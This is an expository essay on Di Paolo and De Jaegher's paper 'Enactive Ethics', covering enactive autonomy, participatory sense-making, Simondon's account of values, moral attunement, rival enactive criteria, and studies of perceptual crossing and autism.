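# Di Paolo and De Jaegher's "Enactive Ethics: Difference Becoming Participation"

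## The paper's aim and the enactive ideas it builds on

*Enactive Ethics: Difference Becoming Participation*, by Ezequiel Di Paolo and Hanne De Jaegher, is a philosophy paper about what one school of cognitive science can offer ethics. The journal *Topoi* published it online on 11 October 2021 and in volume 41 the following year. Its central claim is that people learn to act well by taking part in encounters with others who differ from them and letting those encounters change them. Rules and careful deliberation help, but they cannot replace this practice.

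The paper builds on the enactive approach, or enaction, which holds that minds arise from what living bodies do, and that agents and their worlds shape each other through activity. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch first proposed it in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), against the then dominant picture of the mind as a processor that takes in information, builds an internal model and computes a response. Di Paolo and De Jaegher say at the outset that enaction is not a theory of ethics, though it can contribute to the foundations of one. They think ethical questions belong to the changing and contested practices of actual communities, and that no abstract theory can be complete or neutral about those practices.

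The paper's modest aim reflects an old dispute over how psychology bears on ethics. Many moral philosophers hold that psychology is about how people behave and judge, while ethics is about how they should. Di Paolo and De Jaegher grant that science cannot dictate values, but they think enactive theory narrows the gap because, on that theory, living bodies have norms before anyone reflects on them. For example, a state can be healthy or unhealthy for an organism, and a movement can be efficient or clumsy. They don't derive ethics from such norms. They hold that human lives develop in open-ended ways, so no biological fact determines how a life ought to go, and we should expect people to disagree about how to live.

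### The living cell

Enactivists use "autonomy" for a way in which processes depend on one another. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) give a procedure for detecting it in *The Enactive Approach*. A scientist watches several processes and interferes with them one by one. If she changes a thermostat's setting, the room becomes warmer or cooler. If she unplugs the air conditioning, temperature regulation stops altogether, and she has found what Di Paolo and Thompson call an enabling relation. She draws an arrow for each enabling relation. Sometimes she finds a group with operational closure, which means that each process in it has an arrow coming from another member and an arrow going to another member.

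A living cell has this kind of closure. Its membrane holds the catalysts of its metabolism together; without it, they would drift apart and the reactions would slow down or stop. The metabolism in turn produces the components that repair the membrane. A system that is closed in this sense can still depend on its surroundings. Plants need sunlight to photosynthesise, but the sun shines whether or not there are plants, so sunlight is an enabling condition outside the loop.

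Closure alone is too easy a condition to meet. In some computer models, a grid of squares forms a closed network of dependencies when it settles into a state where each square stays the same because its neighbours do. Di Paolo and Thompson therefore add a second condition, precariousness, which means that each process in the network would run down if the rest of the network did not sustain it. A cell's membrane, for example, would decay if left to itself. The cell lasts only because its processes keep one another from stopping, which requires a continuing supply of energy and matter from outside. A system is autonomous, in the technical sense, when it is both operationally closed and precarious.

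The ethics paper relies on that second condition, which has turned out to need more work. Two years later, in *The theoretical foundations of enaction* (2023), Beer and Di Paolo distinguished three types of fragility within it (systemic, processual and thermodynamic). They illustrated each with a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid of the Game of Life, a computer model whose squares switch on and off by fixed rules.

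An autonomous system that only persists does not make sense of anything. Some autonomous systems also register whether their condition is improving or deteriorating and adjust accordingly, an ability Di Paolo and Thompson call adaptivity. For such an organism, parts of its surroundings are good or bad. Sugar, for example, is food for a bacterium only because of the bacterium's metabolism. Sense-making is how an autonomous agent regulates its dealings with the world according to what matters for its way of life.

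Research on bacteria gives the idea some empirical support. Di Paolo and Thompson point to evidence that the way bacteria swim towards nutrients often depends on their metabolic state, although biologists studied it for decades as if it did not. Some species are not attracted to a chemical that excites their sensors just as a nutrient would but that they cannot metabolise. When experimenters block the metabolism of one attractant, the bacteria stop swimming towards it but still swim towards others. Matthew Egbert and colleagues reproduced several of these behaviours in a computer model in which metabolism modulates movement. Enactivists make the further claim that a bacterium has a point of view because its behaviour depends in this way on what a chemical does for it. The swimming experiments do not settle that claim.

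Di Paolo and De Jaegher sum up sense-making as "active non-indifference" and find a structure of caring in every instance of it. This stretches the word "caring" a long way, since a bacterium cares about sugar in this sense but has no concern for anyone's good. They need only a weaker point from biology, which is that things matter to living beings from the start. A theory of ethics therefore does not have to explain how value gets added to a world of neutral facts.

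Di Paolo and De Jaegher then set three requirements for a minimal agent. First, it must produce itself as an individual, as a cell does, and so have a perspective on the world. Second, it must be able to modulate its coupling with the environment. A bacterium can do this by swimming away, but a stone in a stream can't change how it and the water act on each other. Third, it must follow norms, modulating the coupling according to the demands of its form of life or norms it has picked up elsewhere.

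Metabolism is one basis for agency in this sense, and habits that sustain themselves through repetition can be another. A person tries to maintain a style of moving and perceiving as well as a body temperature. Because acts also shape the agent that performs them, no agent is ever finished. Di Paolo and De Jaegher call this continuing formation of a body or person through acts, relations and history "becoming". They take it to be collective and open-ended in human beings, though it looks limited in organisms that keep to their species' way of life.

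### Two people in a corridor

Human becoming is collective because people do much of their sense-making together. In *Participatory Sense-Making*, De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007) explained how. They objected to theories in which social understanding consists of one person watching another and inferring hidden intentions, a "Rear Window approach", after Hitchcock's film about a man who spies on his neighbours. They started instead from the encounter between people, and their best-known example is the awkward moment when two people try to pass each other in a corridor and keep stepping to the same side.

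Two people walk towards each other in a narrow corridor. Each steps aside to let the other pass, but both happen to choose the same side. They are still face to face, with little room to do anything but step the other way, so both do. Their sidesteps keep them opposite each other, which prompts the next sidestep. The encounter goes on for a few seconds although both want it to end. It stops when one of them does something different, such as inviting the other to go first.

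The loop resembles the one between membrane and metabolism. Sidesteps maintain the symmetry, the symmetry leads to more sidesteps, and neither would last without the other. De Jaegher and Di Paolo therefore attribute a temporary autonomy to the interaction. They deliberately chose an unwanted encounter, since a good conversation might last simply because both partners enjoy it. A sceptic can still reply that two walkers, their habits and the width of the corridor explain everything that happens. Intentions cannot explain the outcome, because both people intended the opposite, but a complete description of both bodies in motion might leave nothing out. This objection need not defeat the ethical argument, which mainly needs the observation that what happens between people can be outside each person's control.

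People who warm one another at a crowded bus stop are not interacting socially, because nobody regulates the exchange of heat. For an interaction to be social, the participants must also stay autonomous, although the interaction may widen or narrow the scope of their autonomy. A dancer who gave up all initiative would be like a doll that the partner carries around the floor. Torture and coercion aim to break a person's autonomy, and De Jaegher and Di Paolo say that the interaction stops being social if they succeed. An interaction can still be social when the loss is smaller. An employee who learns in a conversation that he has lost his job loses a role, but he can still react.

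The corridor encounter changes little or nothing about what things mean to the two walkers. In participatory sense-making, by contrast, an interaction with some autonomy of its own shapes how each participant makes sense of things. De Jaegher and Di Paolo illustrate this with a conversation over a video link that delays the sound. One speaker calls a presentation pretty good, mistakes the delay for disagreement, and waters down her praise. Her colleague, who may have shared her original enthusiasm, then gives a lukewarm reply. They may arrive at a lukewarm judgement that neither held before the call. In the strongest cases of participatory sense-making, people create something together that none of them could have made alone.

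The two kinds of autonomy can conflict. What keeps an interaction going may frustrate what either person wants from it, and what the two people want may end the interaction. Di Paolo and De Jaegher treat this "primordial tension" as more basic than any inborn friendliness towards others, and their account of language starts from it. In *From participatory sense-making to language*, Cuffari, Di Paolo and De Jaegher (2014) presented language as an activity, a form of adaptive social sense-making. They extended the argument in the book *Linguistic Bodies* (2018), which moves step by step from bodies that must cope with the norms of their shared encounters to bodies that speak. Speakers absorb the utterances of others, so other people's voices become part of who they are. They also become able to reflect on their own acts, to criticise, to break habits and to begin new ways of relating. On this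 view, being a person means continuing to form in a community of other speakers.

### Knowing as engagement

If people help to form one another, then we cannot get to know someone by observing them from outside. *Loving and knowing* (De Jaegher, 2019) develops this idea into a general account of knowing as an engagement that changes both knower and known. De Jaegher takes the account's central idea, letting-be, from the philosopher Kym Maclaren, along with the example of a trainer who cares about his horse only as a means of making money. He drills it constantly and disregards its need to roam and play, and the horse grows sullen and eventually breaks down. The trainer may be right about what the horse can earn, but he has forced it to fit one narrow idea of what it is, and harming the horse in this way is the same event as failing to know it.

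De Jaegher calls this failure overdetermination, in which the knower decides too much of what the known can be. In underdetermination, the knower withdraws, perhaps in the name of respect, and so never enters a serious relation. Letting-be means engaging with someone or something while avoiding both. The right amount of determining varies with the moment and the relation, and De Jaegher offers no measure for it. She suggests that people know the balance best from love, in which she includes friendship and the bond between parent and child.

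De Jaegher's account matters for dementia care. Psychologists test emotional skill by asking patients to sort photographs of faces into categories such as happy, sad and angry. People with dementia get worse at this, and the usual conclusion is that they lose their emotional capacities. But De Jaegher writes that those close to them find emotional connection is among the last things to go, and that it shows in eye contact, in touch, or in sitting together on a park bench. She reports no measurements here, but a sorting task is a poor test of a capacity that appears mainly between people, and guidelines for carers based on it may wrongly treat that capacity as lost.

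The claim that knowing always changes both knower and known is harder to accept. De Jaegher considers the stars, which seem unaffected by astronomers, and answers that the difference in timescale misleads us and that discoveries about the universe keep changing how humans understand their place in it. This shows that the knowers change, but not that the stars do. Mutual change is familiar between people, though, and ethics is mostly concerned with people. Di Paolo and De Jaegher use the account both to describe knowing, which involves engagement, and to judge it, since it goes worse when one side dominates or drops out. They allow for exceptions when one party refuses to engage or when engagement would keep a dangerous pattern going, and a person then has to judge whether to continue.

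### A place for ethics on the map

Others had already drawn ethical conclusions from enactive ideas. In *Ethical Know-How* (1999), Varela drew on the Confucian *Mencius* and Buddhist thought to argue that acting ethically is a kind of expertise acquired through practice, rather than a matter of following abstract rules. Colombetti and Torrance (2009), in *Emotion and ethics*, focused on interaction instead of individual expertise. They argued that participatory sense-making always involves feeling, and that the way an interaction unfolds gives it an ethical character that moral theory should assess. Urban (2014), in *Toward an expansion of an enactive ethics*, replied that they had considered only pairs of people face to face. He proposed an alliance with care ethics, a largely feminist tradition that begins from human dependence and had spent decades studying the institutions and inequalities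 of power that enactivists were only starting to discuss.

Di Paolo and De Jaegher map where such work fits, rather than extending any one of these proposals. Their map is a triangle whose corners stand for three long-standing concerns of Western philosophy: Being (what there is), Knowing (knowledge, truth and judgement) and Doing (action and politics). The enactive ideas go along the sides. Sense-making lies between Knowing and Doing, because a bacterium swimming towards food does not first find something out and then act on it. Agency and becoming lie between Being and Doing, because an agent's actions keep it in existence and change what it is. Engaged knowing lies between Knowing and Being, because people change somewhat as they come to know each other.

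Di Paolo and De Jaegher hold that the triangle's sides are more basic than its corners, and that philosophers arrived at the corners, Being, Knowing and Doing, by separating what living beings do as a single activity. The corners keep a secondary role, each bearing on the opposite side. Being bears on sense-making, because only a body with norms of its own can make sense of anything. Doing bears on engaged knowing, because engagement consists of particular acts. Knowing bears on agency and becoming, and the authors locate ethics in this last relation.

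Their reason is that an act, whether or not it achieves its aim, opens some possibilities of further becoming and closes others, for the agent and for everyone it affects. This is true even of very simple agents, which don't know it. Human beings can know something of what their acts make possible or prevent, so they can ask which possibilities are worth pursuing. On this reading, Socrates' question of how one should live is one that unfinished beings ask about where they and others are heading. If Di Paolo and De Jaegher had put ethics at the corner of Being, it would have had to rest on a fixed human nature. If they had left it with sense-making, staying viable might have seemed a sufficient standard, and a flourishing bacterium would meet it.

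They call the map imperfect and value-laden, and it cannot settle much by itself. Someone who believes in a fixed human nature could redraw it with ethics at the corner of Being. Di Paolo and De Jaegher place ethics elsewhere, so they have to explain how anyone can tell a better possibility from a worse one when neither human nature nor a general rule decides the matter. They try to do so with an account of difference between people and of a practised skill they call moral attunement.

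## The philosophical argument: difference, values and moral attunement

Di Paolo and De Jaegher arrive at their idea of difference by disagreeing with Emmanuel Levinas, a French philosopher who held that ethics begins when one person comes face to face with another. He thought that in the other's face we meet alterity, an otherness that nobody can fully grasp. Shortly before their paper appeared, other philosophers had proposed adopting this idea in enaction.

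### The dispute over Levinas

Métais and Villalobos (2020), in *Embodied ethics*, explain Levinas by contrasting people with objects. Someone looking at a cube cannot see its far side but takes it for granted, so the whole cube fits into her world. Another person does not fit in this way. Levinas's extreme example is murder. A killer may easily overpower his victim physically, but he still meets in her face a command not to kill, which addresses him whether or not he obeys. For Levinas, ethics originates in this experience, in which a person stops being the centre of his own world and has to answer to someone else.

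Métais and Villalobos think enaction needs this idea for two reasons. First, Colombetti and Torrance had called social interaction inevitably ethical without explaining what "ethical" means, and Levinas offers an explanation. Second, he exposes a gap in enactive theory, which holds that things matter to an organism because its own existence is precarious. That does not obviously explain how it could come to care about someone else's hunger or death.

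Dierckxsens (2020), in *Enactive Cognition and the Other*, makes a related point about patients who have artificial limbs. Many are elderly and struggle constantly with the prosthesis. Good care requires realistic goals and clear communication, which are matters of know-how. But however skilled the staff become, they cannot feel what the patient feels or suffer in his place. Dierckxsens concludes that responsibility for another person goes beyond anything participation can achieve. He also discusses a psychopathic murderer, whose acts require a response even though no response can undo them. He thinks it is too simple to call such violence a failure of participation.

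Di Paolo and De Jaegher reply that otherness is real but relative and changing. Levinas contrasts the other person with objects that the self has already mastered. Di Paolo and De Jaegher cite evidence that people learn to perceive objects as independent of themselves only after learning to relate to others, which would mean that the self was never alone with its objects. People also absorb one another's words and habits. Strangers become familiar, close friends can become strangers, and people often surprise themselves. Di Paolo and De Jaegher also use Kym Maclaren's view that people always "transgress" one another, meaning that they enter and alter each other's lives whenever they meet. On this view, we never know anyone completely, because everyone keeps changing, but no part of a person is in principle unknowable.

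Di Paolo and De Jaegher then need another source for the ethical demand, and find it in the Danish philosopher Knud Løgstrup. He observed that people normally meet with a natural trust, much as they trust the ground to hold them. Someone who asks a passer-by for directions has put herself slightly in his hands. Her trust creates an unspoken demand that he treat her well, which includes knowing how to speak to her and when to keep his distance. He can feel this demand without finding her unfathomable.

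A Levinasian could answer that getting to know people better does not affect the otherness Levinas had in mind, because it does not depend on their having unfamiliar features. A wife of forty years may know exactly when her husband's leg will hurt, but she still can't have the pain for him. Lenzo (2022) suggests a further answer in *Ethics of interaction*, where he argues that enactivists fail to distinguish a participant's view from an observer's. An observer sees two people shaping each other, but a participant finds that she herself has to respond, whether or not the other person responds to her. Lenzo also points out that in Levinas's later book, *Otherwise than Being*, responsibility for others belongs to the self from the beginning. Di Paolo and De Jaegher are replying to the earlier *Totality and Infinity*, in which the other interrupts a self that had been enjoying the world alone.

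This answer is right that nobody can live through another person's experience. But that is true of every relationship, so the hospital staff cannot learn from it what this patient needs. They have to find out from him, and staff who dwell on how unknowable he is may stop asking. Making the demand so one-sided is also risky. Pescador Canales and Mojica (2022), in *Making us Autonomous*, object that an ethics of giving oneself up for the other neglects the care people owe themselves, and that an interaction requires all its participants to keep their autonomy.

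"Enactive Ethics" only partly closes the gap that Métais and Villalobos found. Others may matter to me because they helped make me who I am, but that gives me no reason to care about a stranger who had no part in it. Løgstrup's account of trust covers strangers who meet, but it contains little about people who affect each other without ever meeting.

### Difference instead of tolerance and togetherness

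Di Paolo and De Jaegher therefore replace Levinas's concept of alterity with difference. They use "difference" to mean real but changing contrasts between people, between groups and within a single person. These contrasts can produce tension, which can lead to change. They don't regard difference as good in itself, so they disagree with some familiar ways of praising it.

One of these is tolerance that gives every way of life its own space. It may lead people to conclude that they have no business questioning or learning from each other, even though it seems generous. Such tolerance is a form of disengagement, the opposite of letting-be. Di Paolo and De Jaegher argue that people who stop relating to others also stop caring about them, and escape both responsibility for them and influence from them.

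Appeals to togetherness also go wrong, because stressing a group's "we" always implies a "them". If people become human through one another, as enactivists believe, members who engage only with their own group will tend to treat it as the whole of humanity, and outsiders will be human to them only in the abstract. Di Paolo and De Jaegher are equally wary of talk of inborn friendliness, because it hides the primordial tension.

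Di Paolo and De Jaegher criticize empathy most harshly. They regard it as something one person decides to extend to another. Like charity, it can be offensive when it comes from people who share responsibility for the other's oppression. A manager who cuts his employees' wages and then says he feels their pain is telling them what they feel without restoring their wages. This objection applies only when someone empathizes without asking the other person about their experience. Someone who is moved by a colleague's distress, asks him about it and accepts that she had misunderstood is already engaging with him, and empathy may even be why she asked.

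Di Paolo and De Jaegher draw their alternative largely from the American poet and essayist Audre Lorde. In 1984 she described difference as "a fund of necessary polarities" from which creativity can spark, and she rejected the idea that people should merely tolerate it. They take from her the idea that people can change through their differences without first removing them. This doesn't require approval of the other side. They write that there is always an enemy, who may be another person or one's own disavowed racism or self-destructive habits. But some differences can produce only contempt, or allow one person to dominate the other. Di Paolo and De Jaegher therefore need an account of value to tell a fruitful tension from a destructive one.

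### Norms, values and acts

They find one in the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who studied how individuals of all kinds come into being. His standard example is a crystal. A liquid can hold more dissolved material than it normally would. This state can last a long time, but it is metastable, meaning stable only until something disturbs it. If a seed crystal drops in, the material takes on a new structure around it. Simondon called the unused potential in the liquid "pre-individual". A crystal stops growing when this potential runs out, whereas living beings keep renewing theirs.

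Simondon applied the same pattern to ethics. Norms belong to a present, provisionally stable arrangement, while values concern its possible transitions to new ones. Suppose a woman looks after her ill father while her brother trains abroad. The family's norms are that she cooks and drives their father to hospital, while her brother phones on Sundays and sends money. If he forgets to phone, he breaks a norm. Now suppose he spends a month's leave at home learning how to wash and lift their father. No norm requires this. Its value is that he and his sister could now divide the work in ways that were impossible before.

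The value of an act therefore depends on how it combines with other acts, and it does not carry over unchanged to other situations. Simondon contrasts this with the view that an act is good if its rule could hold for everyone. He describes acts as a network because each one can change the significance of many others, including earlier ones. A moral act can develop further together with other people's acts, as the brother's month at home does. A non-moral act stays closed in on itself, as the brother's payments would if he sent them only to be done with the matter.

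An immoral act destroys the significance of other acts and prevents new ones from connecting with others. If the brother told their relatives that his sister had stayed only to inherit the house, he would change what six years of care meant to the family, and they would see her next kindness as calculated. Simondon doubted whether such destruction should count as an act, which is odd, since a person can do it deliberately and be blamed for it.

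Di Paolo and De Jaegher add that the manner of an act matters. Their example is a remark to a friend who feels insecure. Suppose she has a job interview tomorrow and someone tells her, "You've always been good with people." If he says it warmly, she may remember times when it was true and go into the interview more confident. If he says it sarcastically, she learns that he doubts her too, and she may wonder whether he meant his earlier compliments. The words are the same in both cases, so a rule about what to say could not distinguish the kind remark from the cruel one.

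Di Paolo and De Jaegher deny that this is the ordinary view that acts are good or bad according to their consequences. They argue that moods and attitudes change what is possible before anything has happened. A meeting of dispirited people usually has narrower prospects than a meeting of enthusiastic ones, even before either group has decided anything. Di Paolo and De Jaegher think hope works this way too, as when one person's determination encourages others who cannot yet see a way forward. But someone who holds the ordinary view could reply that a change in people's prospects is itself a consequence. A clearer difference from that view is that Simondon offers no quantity, such as happiness, to add up across everyone affected.

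### Moral attunement

If values lie in what a situation could become, people need some way of noticing them. Di Paolo and De Jaegher call this moral attunement, a practised skill of sensing and responding to such possibilities. They build on Varela's idea of ethical know-how, but stress that the skill is often shared and that using it changes the situation.

The example of the insecure friend shows why deliberation is not enough. Someone may decide through careful thought to encourage her, but he has to notice in the moment that she has just gone quiet and that this is the wrong time for a joke. Deliberation works with general descriptions of past or imagined cases, while the actual conversation keeps changing. He picks up much of what matters from her posture, timing and tone, and he responds partly through his own. Di Paolo and De Jaegher regard deliberation as useful but incomplete. There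 is good reason to call it necessary as well, because a person who feels in tune with a situation may simply be comfortable in an unjust one, and he may find this out only by stepping back to ask who suffers so that he can be comfortable.

The paper's main example of shared attunement is consciousness raising, in which members of a group compare their experiences and discover a pattern that none of them could see alone. Each woman in an office might blame herself for missing a promotion until they talk and notice that the same thing has happened to all of them. Their discovery also makes new acts possible, such as a joint complaint. Di Paolo and De Jaegher call this shared skill transindividual because it exists in the relations between people as well as in each person.

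Di Paolo and De Jaegher use attunement to connect virtue ethics with care ethics. Virtue ethics is concerned with what kind of person one should become and gives a central place to practical wisdom. They draw on the philosopher Donald Landes's reading of Simondon, in which a virtuous person uses this wisdom to deal with norms and values responsibly, a non-virtuous person withdraws from relations, and a vicious person tries to freeze a situation or block its alternatives. For them, caring means being attuned to how others are developing and acting to nurture, protect or repair that development. Care for the sick helps to reverse the narrowing of their world, and care for the oppressed may require breaking up the arrangements that hold them back. Virtue is then the cultivated skill that people exercise when they care, and they acquire it only by engaging with others.

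Nel Noddings, a philosopher of education and care, gives the example of a pupil who learns what the teacher set out to teach but comes to hate the subject and the teacher. Noddings says the instruction succeeded but the education failed. In Simondon's terms, the teacher met the norm of the lesson, since the pupil can pass the test. But the way she taught has made him less likely to read another book on the subject or ask her for help. An attuned teacher would have noticed his growing dislike in time to change how she taught.

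### Which possibilities are good?

Noddings's example persuades because most readers already think curiosity is better than hatred of a subject. The talk of possibilities does not establish this. A pupil who learns to pick locks gains possibilities too, and so does a recruit to a violent gang who finds comrades and a purpose there. Some good acts also close possibilities, such as making and keeping a promise. If opening possibilities were all that mattered, the theory would count too many things as good and fail to explain the value of commitment.

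Di Paolo and De Jaegher have a partial answer in Simondon's account of the immoral act. Possibilities that exist only because other people are held back count against an arrangement. A gang that lives by extortion, for example, gains its possibilities by blocking those of shopkeepers. The same reasoning explains why the paper favours ending oppression, even though this narrows what oppressors can do.

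That answer does not help when nobody is oppressing anyone. In the family example, suppose the brother has not yet spent his month at home, and a university in another city offers his sister a place she has wanted for years and will not be offered again. Their father wants to remain in his house, and the family can't afford paid care. If she accepts, her brother must come home and give up his training for good. If she refuses, she stays and he qualifies. Either choice gives one of them more options and the other fewer, though neither is trying to dominate.

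Di Paolo and De Jaegher say no general rule can settle such cases, because ethical questions arise in particular situations and involve several goods that nobody can reduce to one. The family would have to work through the matter together, each of them ready to change. This is a substantive answer because the options may change as they talk. Once he understands how his wish burdens his children, the father might agree to spend part of the year with a cousin, a possibility that a rule applied to the original options would have missed.

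But the family may talk honestly for months and still disagree. The sister thinks six years of care give her a claim to go. Her brother thinks that she freely chose to stay and that he built his life on her choice. Both may feel attuned to the situation. A chess player who misjudges a position usually finds out by losing, but the paper describes nothing similar that would show either sibling to be mistaken. It also gives no guidance on how much past sacrifice should count, or on whose judgement should prevail if a decision cannot wait. Other theories that reject general rules face similar trouble, but many of them include at least some account of what a good human life contains or what people owe one another. Di Paolo and De Jaegher leave both largely open.

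### Other enactive criteria

Pescador Canales and Mojica try to supply a firmer standard. They hold that moral questions arise wherever one person can irrevocably change another's autonomy, meaning the ability to maintain one's identity through the possibilities one's surroundings offer. In their view, people should at least not diminish their own or others' chances to cultivate autonomy, and ideally should increase them. Helping an old person onto a bus, for example, is good because it lets him visit his friends. Pescador Canales and Mojica let communities decide how to care for autonomy but require that they do so, and therefore reject slavery and genital mutilation in any culture.

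This is a clearer minimum than anything in Di Paolo and De Jaegher's paper, but it still requires judgements about which kinds of autonomy matter most. Pescador Canales and Mojica acknowledge that some communities treat genital cutting as the way a girl becomes a respectable woman, and that she depends on this recognition in her dealings with others. They rightly condemn the practice because it harms her autonomy, but to reach that verdict they must rank control over one's body above social recognition. They also accept that there is a dilemma when one person's autonomy can grow only if another's shrinks, and they offer no universal rules beyond care for autonomy. Their standard would forbid the brother to lock his sister in the house but would not settle whether she should leave.

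In *The ethics of sense-making*, Weichold and Candiotto (2023) examine how people interpret their situations. In their example, a neighbour says that the way you clean the shared stairs is useless. You might hear this as an insult or as an invitation to a respectful discussion, and your interpretation will affect what happens next. People do not fully control such reactions, but Weichold and Candiotto think it is useful to hold them responsible for their sense-making, because they can then learn to improve it. They propose six values as guidance rather than a complete theory: mindfulness, inner freedom, autonomy, openness, selflessness and agency. They leave open when one may interfere with someone else's way of seeing things.

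Their advice could help the sister notice that she has been treating her brother's absence as indifference, but it would not tell the siblings how to divide the burden. It also conflicts with Di Paolo and De Jaegher's distrust of appeals to mindful awareness that smooth over real conflicts. Weichold and Candiotto describe a man called John who sees himself as a victim of social structures and has given up hope. They suggest he might do better to see himself as a responsible agent, even if this self-image is partly fictional. The women in the office, by contrast, gained the power to act when they stopped treating their missed promotions as personal failures and recognised the structure behind them. Taking responsibility for one's own sense-making is good advice when the interpretation is the problem, but it can mislead people who have understood their situation correctly.

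A third approach is to question whether anyone has the standing to judge. *Who's to Blame for Injustice?*, a critique of enactive ethics inspired by the American philosopher Joseph Rouse, challenges the distinction between norms and values. According to this critique, Di Paolo and De Jaegher write as if a person could first follow the norms of her practices and then choose whether to open herself to others. On Rouse's view, people can respond only to what makes sense within the practices they already share, and those practices change whenever anyone takes part in them. Someone who looks closed to others may be protecting the only way of life that makes sense to her, so it is a mistake to blame her for failing to engage. *Who's to Blame for Injustice?* also asks who decides whether one person is closing off the other's possibilities when the victim and the supposed perpetrator disagree.

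The charge about free choice is weaker against Di Paolo and De Jaegher than the critique suggests, because they too think that shared practices form people and that moral skill is often collective. The question of who decides is harder for them to answer. They could point to consciousness raising, which gives people who have been ignored a voice in the judgement. This improves the judgement, but it can still be wrong, because a group can also convince itself of an imaginary grievance.

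Giving up blame creates a problem for the critique. If every exclusion is an attempt to keep a way of life intelligible, then so was the slaveholder's, and the critique leaves little basis for judging that the slave was right and the slaveholder wrong. Rouse himself writes of finding "more adequate ways to live together", but someone still has to judge which ways are more adequate.

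## What studies of human interaction add

Di Paolo and De Jaegher report no experiment. They write that demonstrating their ideas in specific cases goes beyond their paper and would require the participation of people already working on those problems. Experiments can't test some of the argument, such as the proposal that values concern a situation's possible transitions. But the argument also rests on claims about how people come to understand each other, and researchers have tested some of these. One is that an encounter itself produces part of the understanding that psychologists usually credit to the individuals in it. Another is that when people who differ misunderstand each other, the cause is often how they relate to each other rather than a fault in one of them.

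### Finding another person by touch

Auvray, Lenay and Stewart (2009), in *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment*, tested the first claim by having two people interact through touch alone. They sat blindfolded in separate rooms, each with one hand on a computer mouse and a finger of the other hand on a small pad of pins. Moving the mouse left or right moved a player's four-pixel-wide avatar along an invisible line that both players shared. The line was 600 pixels long, and its ends joined to form a loop. The pins rose whenever the avatar touched something, and the players had no other information.

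Each player could meet three things of the same width: an object that stayed still, the partner's avatar, and a lure that copied the partner's every movement from 50 pixels away. When the two avatars met, both players felt it, but when a player touched the lure, the partner felt nothing. The players knew that they might meet a fixed object, a moving object and a person, but they did not know how the moving object worked. Their task was to click whenever they thought they had met their partner.

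Lenay and Stewart (2012), in *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions*, restate the results for the ten pairs. Contact with the partner preceded 66% of the clicks, contact with the lure 23%, and contact with the fixed object 11%. Even so, the players could not tell a person from a perfect copy of that person's movements. They clicked on the partner more often mainly because they touched the partner more often. Of all the touches they felt, 52% came from the partner and only 15% from the lure. Once they had touched something that moved, they were about as likely to click whether it was the partner or the lure.

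The difference in contacts arose because people exploring by touch turn back to feel an object again. When two avatars meet, both players turn back, so they keep meeting. A player who touches the lure also turns back, but the partner has felt nothing and moves on, taking the lure along. As with the two people stuck in the corridor, the players' adjustments keep them together, though neither has worked out who is there.

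Enactivists took this as evidence that interaction can be part of social cognition itself. Michael and Overgaard (2012), in *Interaction and social cognition*, disagree. They think the interaction makes each player's task easier, but that individuals still do the judging. The data from the ten pairs fit this view well. The pairs spent so much of their time in contact that a player who clicked at random would have scored about as well. Di Paolo, Rohde and Iizuka, in *Sensitivity to social contingency or stability of interaction*, modelled the task with simulated agents, and such models support the explanation based on mutual turning back. The models also support the individualist view, because an agent that only keeps returning to its partner has not recognised anyone.

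Lenay and Stewart then gave each object its own sound and asked twenty people to say which sound belonged to the partner. They were right 77.5% of the time, and 85% by the last of four sessions. This shows that individuals can learn something from the interaction, but the participants could have identified the partner's sound by noticing which moving object they heard most often.

Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami (2014), in *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans*, raised that objection and changed the instructions. They told each of 17 pairs that they were a team and should help each other. Only one click per player counted in each of 15 one-minute trials. Median accuracy was 92%, and this time random clicking could not explain the result. A contact with the partner led to a click 1.17% of the time, compared with 0.65% for the copy and 0.20% for the fixed object.

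Both players clicked correctly in 131 trials and only one did in 76. When both succeeded, they tended to click close together in time, although neither could feel the other's click. They had also taken turns more before clicking, one moving while the other kept still. They reported a clearer sense of the partner, averaging 3.11 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.75 when only one player was right. *The Feeling Is Mutual*, a later version with 20 trials per pair, also linked a clear experience of the partner to mutual recognition and not to one-sided recognition.

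Froese and colleagues conclude that interaction partly constitutes social cognition. An individualist can accept all their data and still say that turn-taking merely gives two separate minds better evidence. On this view, if I stop moving and you come back to me, I learn that you are responsive, but I draw that conclusion myself. The experiment can't settle whether the thinking happens partly in the interaction or only in each person. It also can't show that cooperation alone improved the players' judgement, because the study differed from the earlier one in other ways, including a larger gap between partner and copy.

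The ethical argument does not depend on settling that dispute. On either reading, no player could have found the partner by skill alone, because the evidence did not exist until the partner responded. A greater difficulty for the argument is that players only had to detect that someone was there, without knowing anything about what that person felt or wanted. One of the most successful players clicked correctly all eleven times and reported each time that they had not experienced the partner at all. People can evidently coordinate very well without the concern for each other that ethics requires.

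### Autism and mutual misunderstanding

Autism is the fullest example in "Enactive Ethics". Di Paolo and De Jaegher say that medicine and psychology have often treated autistic people as objects of research without properly engaging with them. Autistic people have responded by comparing their experiences and speaking for themselves, which Di Paolo and De Jaegher regard as consciousness raising. They want people with experience of autism to lead the conversation, and think this should change how scientists design and interpret research.

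In *On the Ontological Status of Autism* (2012), Damian Milton, a sociologist who is himself autistic, proposed that when an autistic and a non-autistic person fail to understand each other, each is having trouble with someone whose experience and manner differ from their own. He called this the double empathy problem. It was an alternative to the theory, standard for decades, that autistic people lack the ability to work out what others think and feel, or have an impaired version of it. Milton added that autistic people often know more about non-autistic society than non-autistic people know about them, because they have to get by in it.

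There is good evidence that non-autistic people contribute to the problem. In 2017 Noah Sasson and colleagues showed people short samples of autistic and non-autistic people's social behaviour. Within seconds, the observers formed worse impressions of the autistic people, and they were less willing to spend time with them. The bias disappeared when observers read only a transcript, so they were reacting to how autistic people looked and sounded, not to what they said.

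In *Autistic Peer-to-Peer Information Transfer Is Highly Effective* (2020), Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested whether the difficulty between autistic and non-autistic people is mutual. They had 72 adults pass a story from person to person in nine chains of eight: three autistic, three non-autistic, and three mixed. The autistic chains preserved as much of the story as the non-autistic ones. The mixed chains lost more of it, and their members reported less rapport. This is what we would expect from Milton's idea, but three chains of each kind is a small number, since one forgetful person affects everyone later in the chain.

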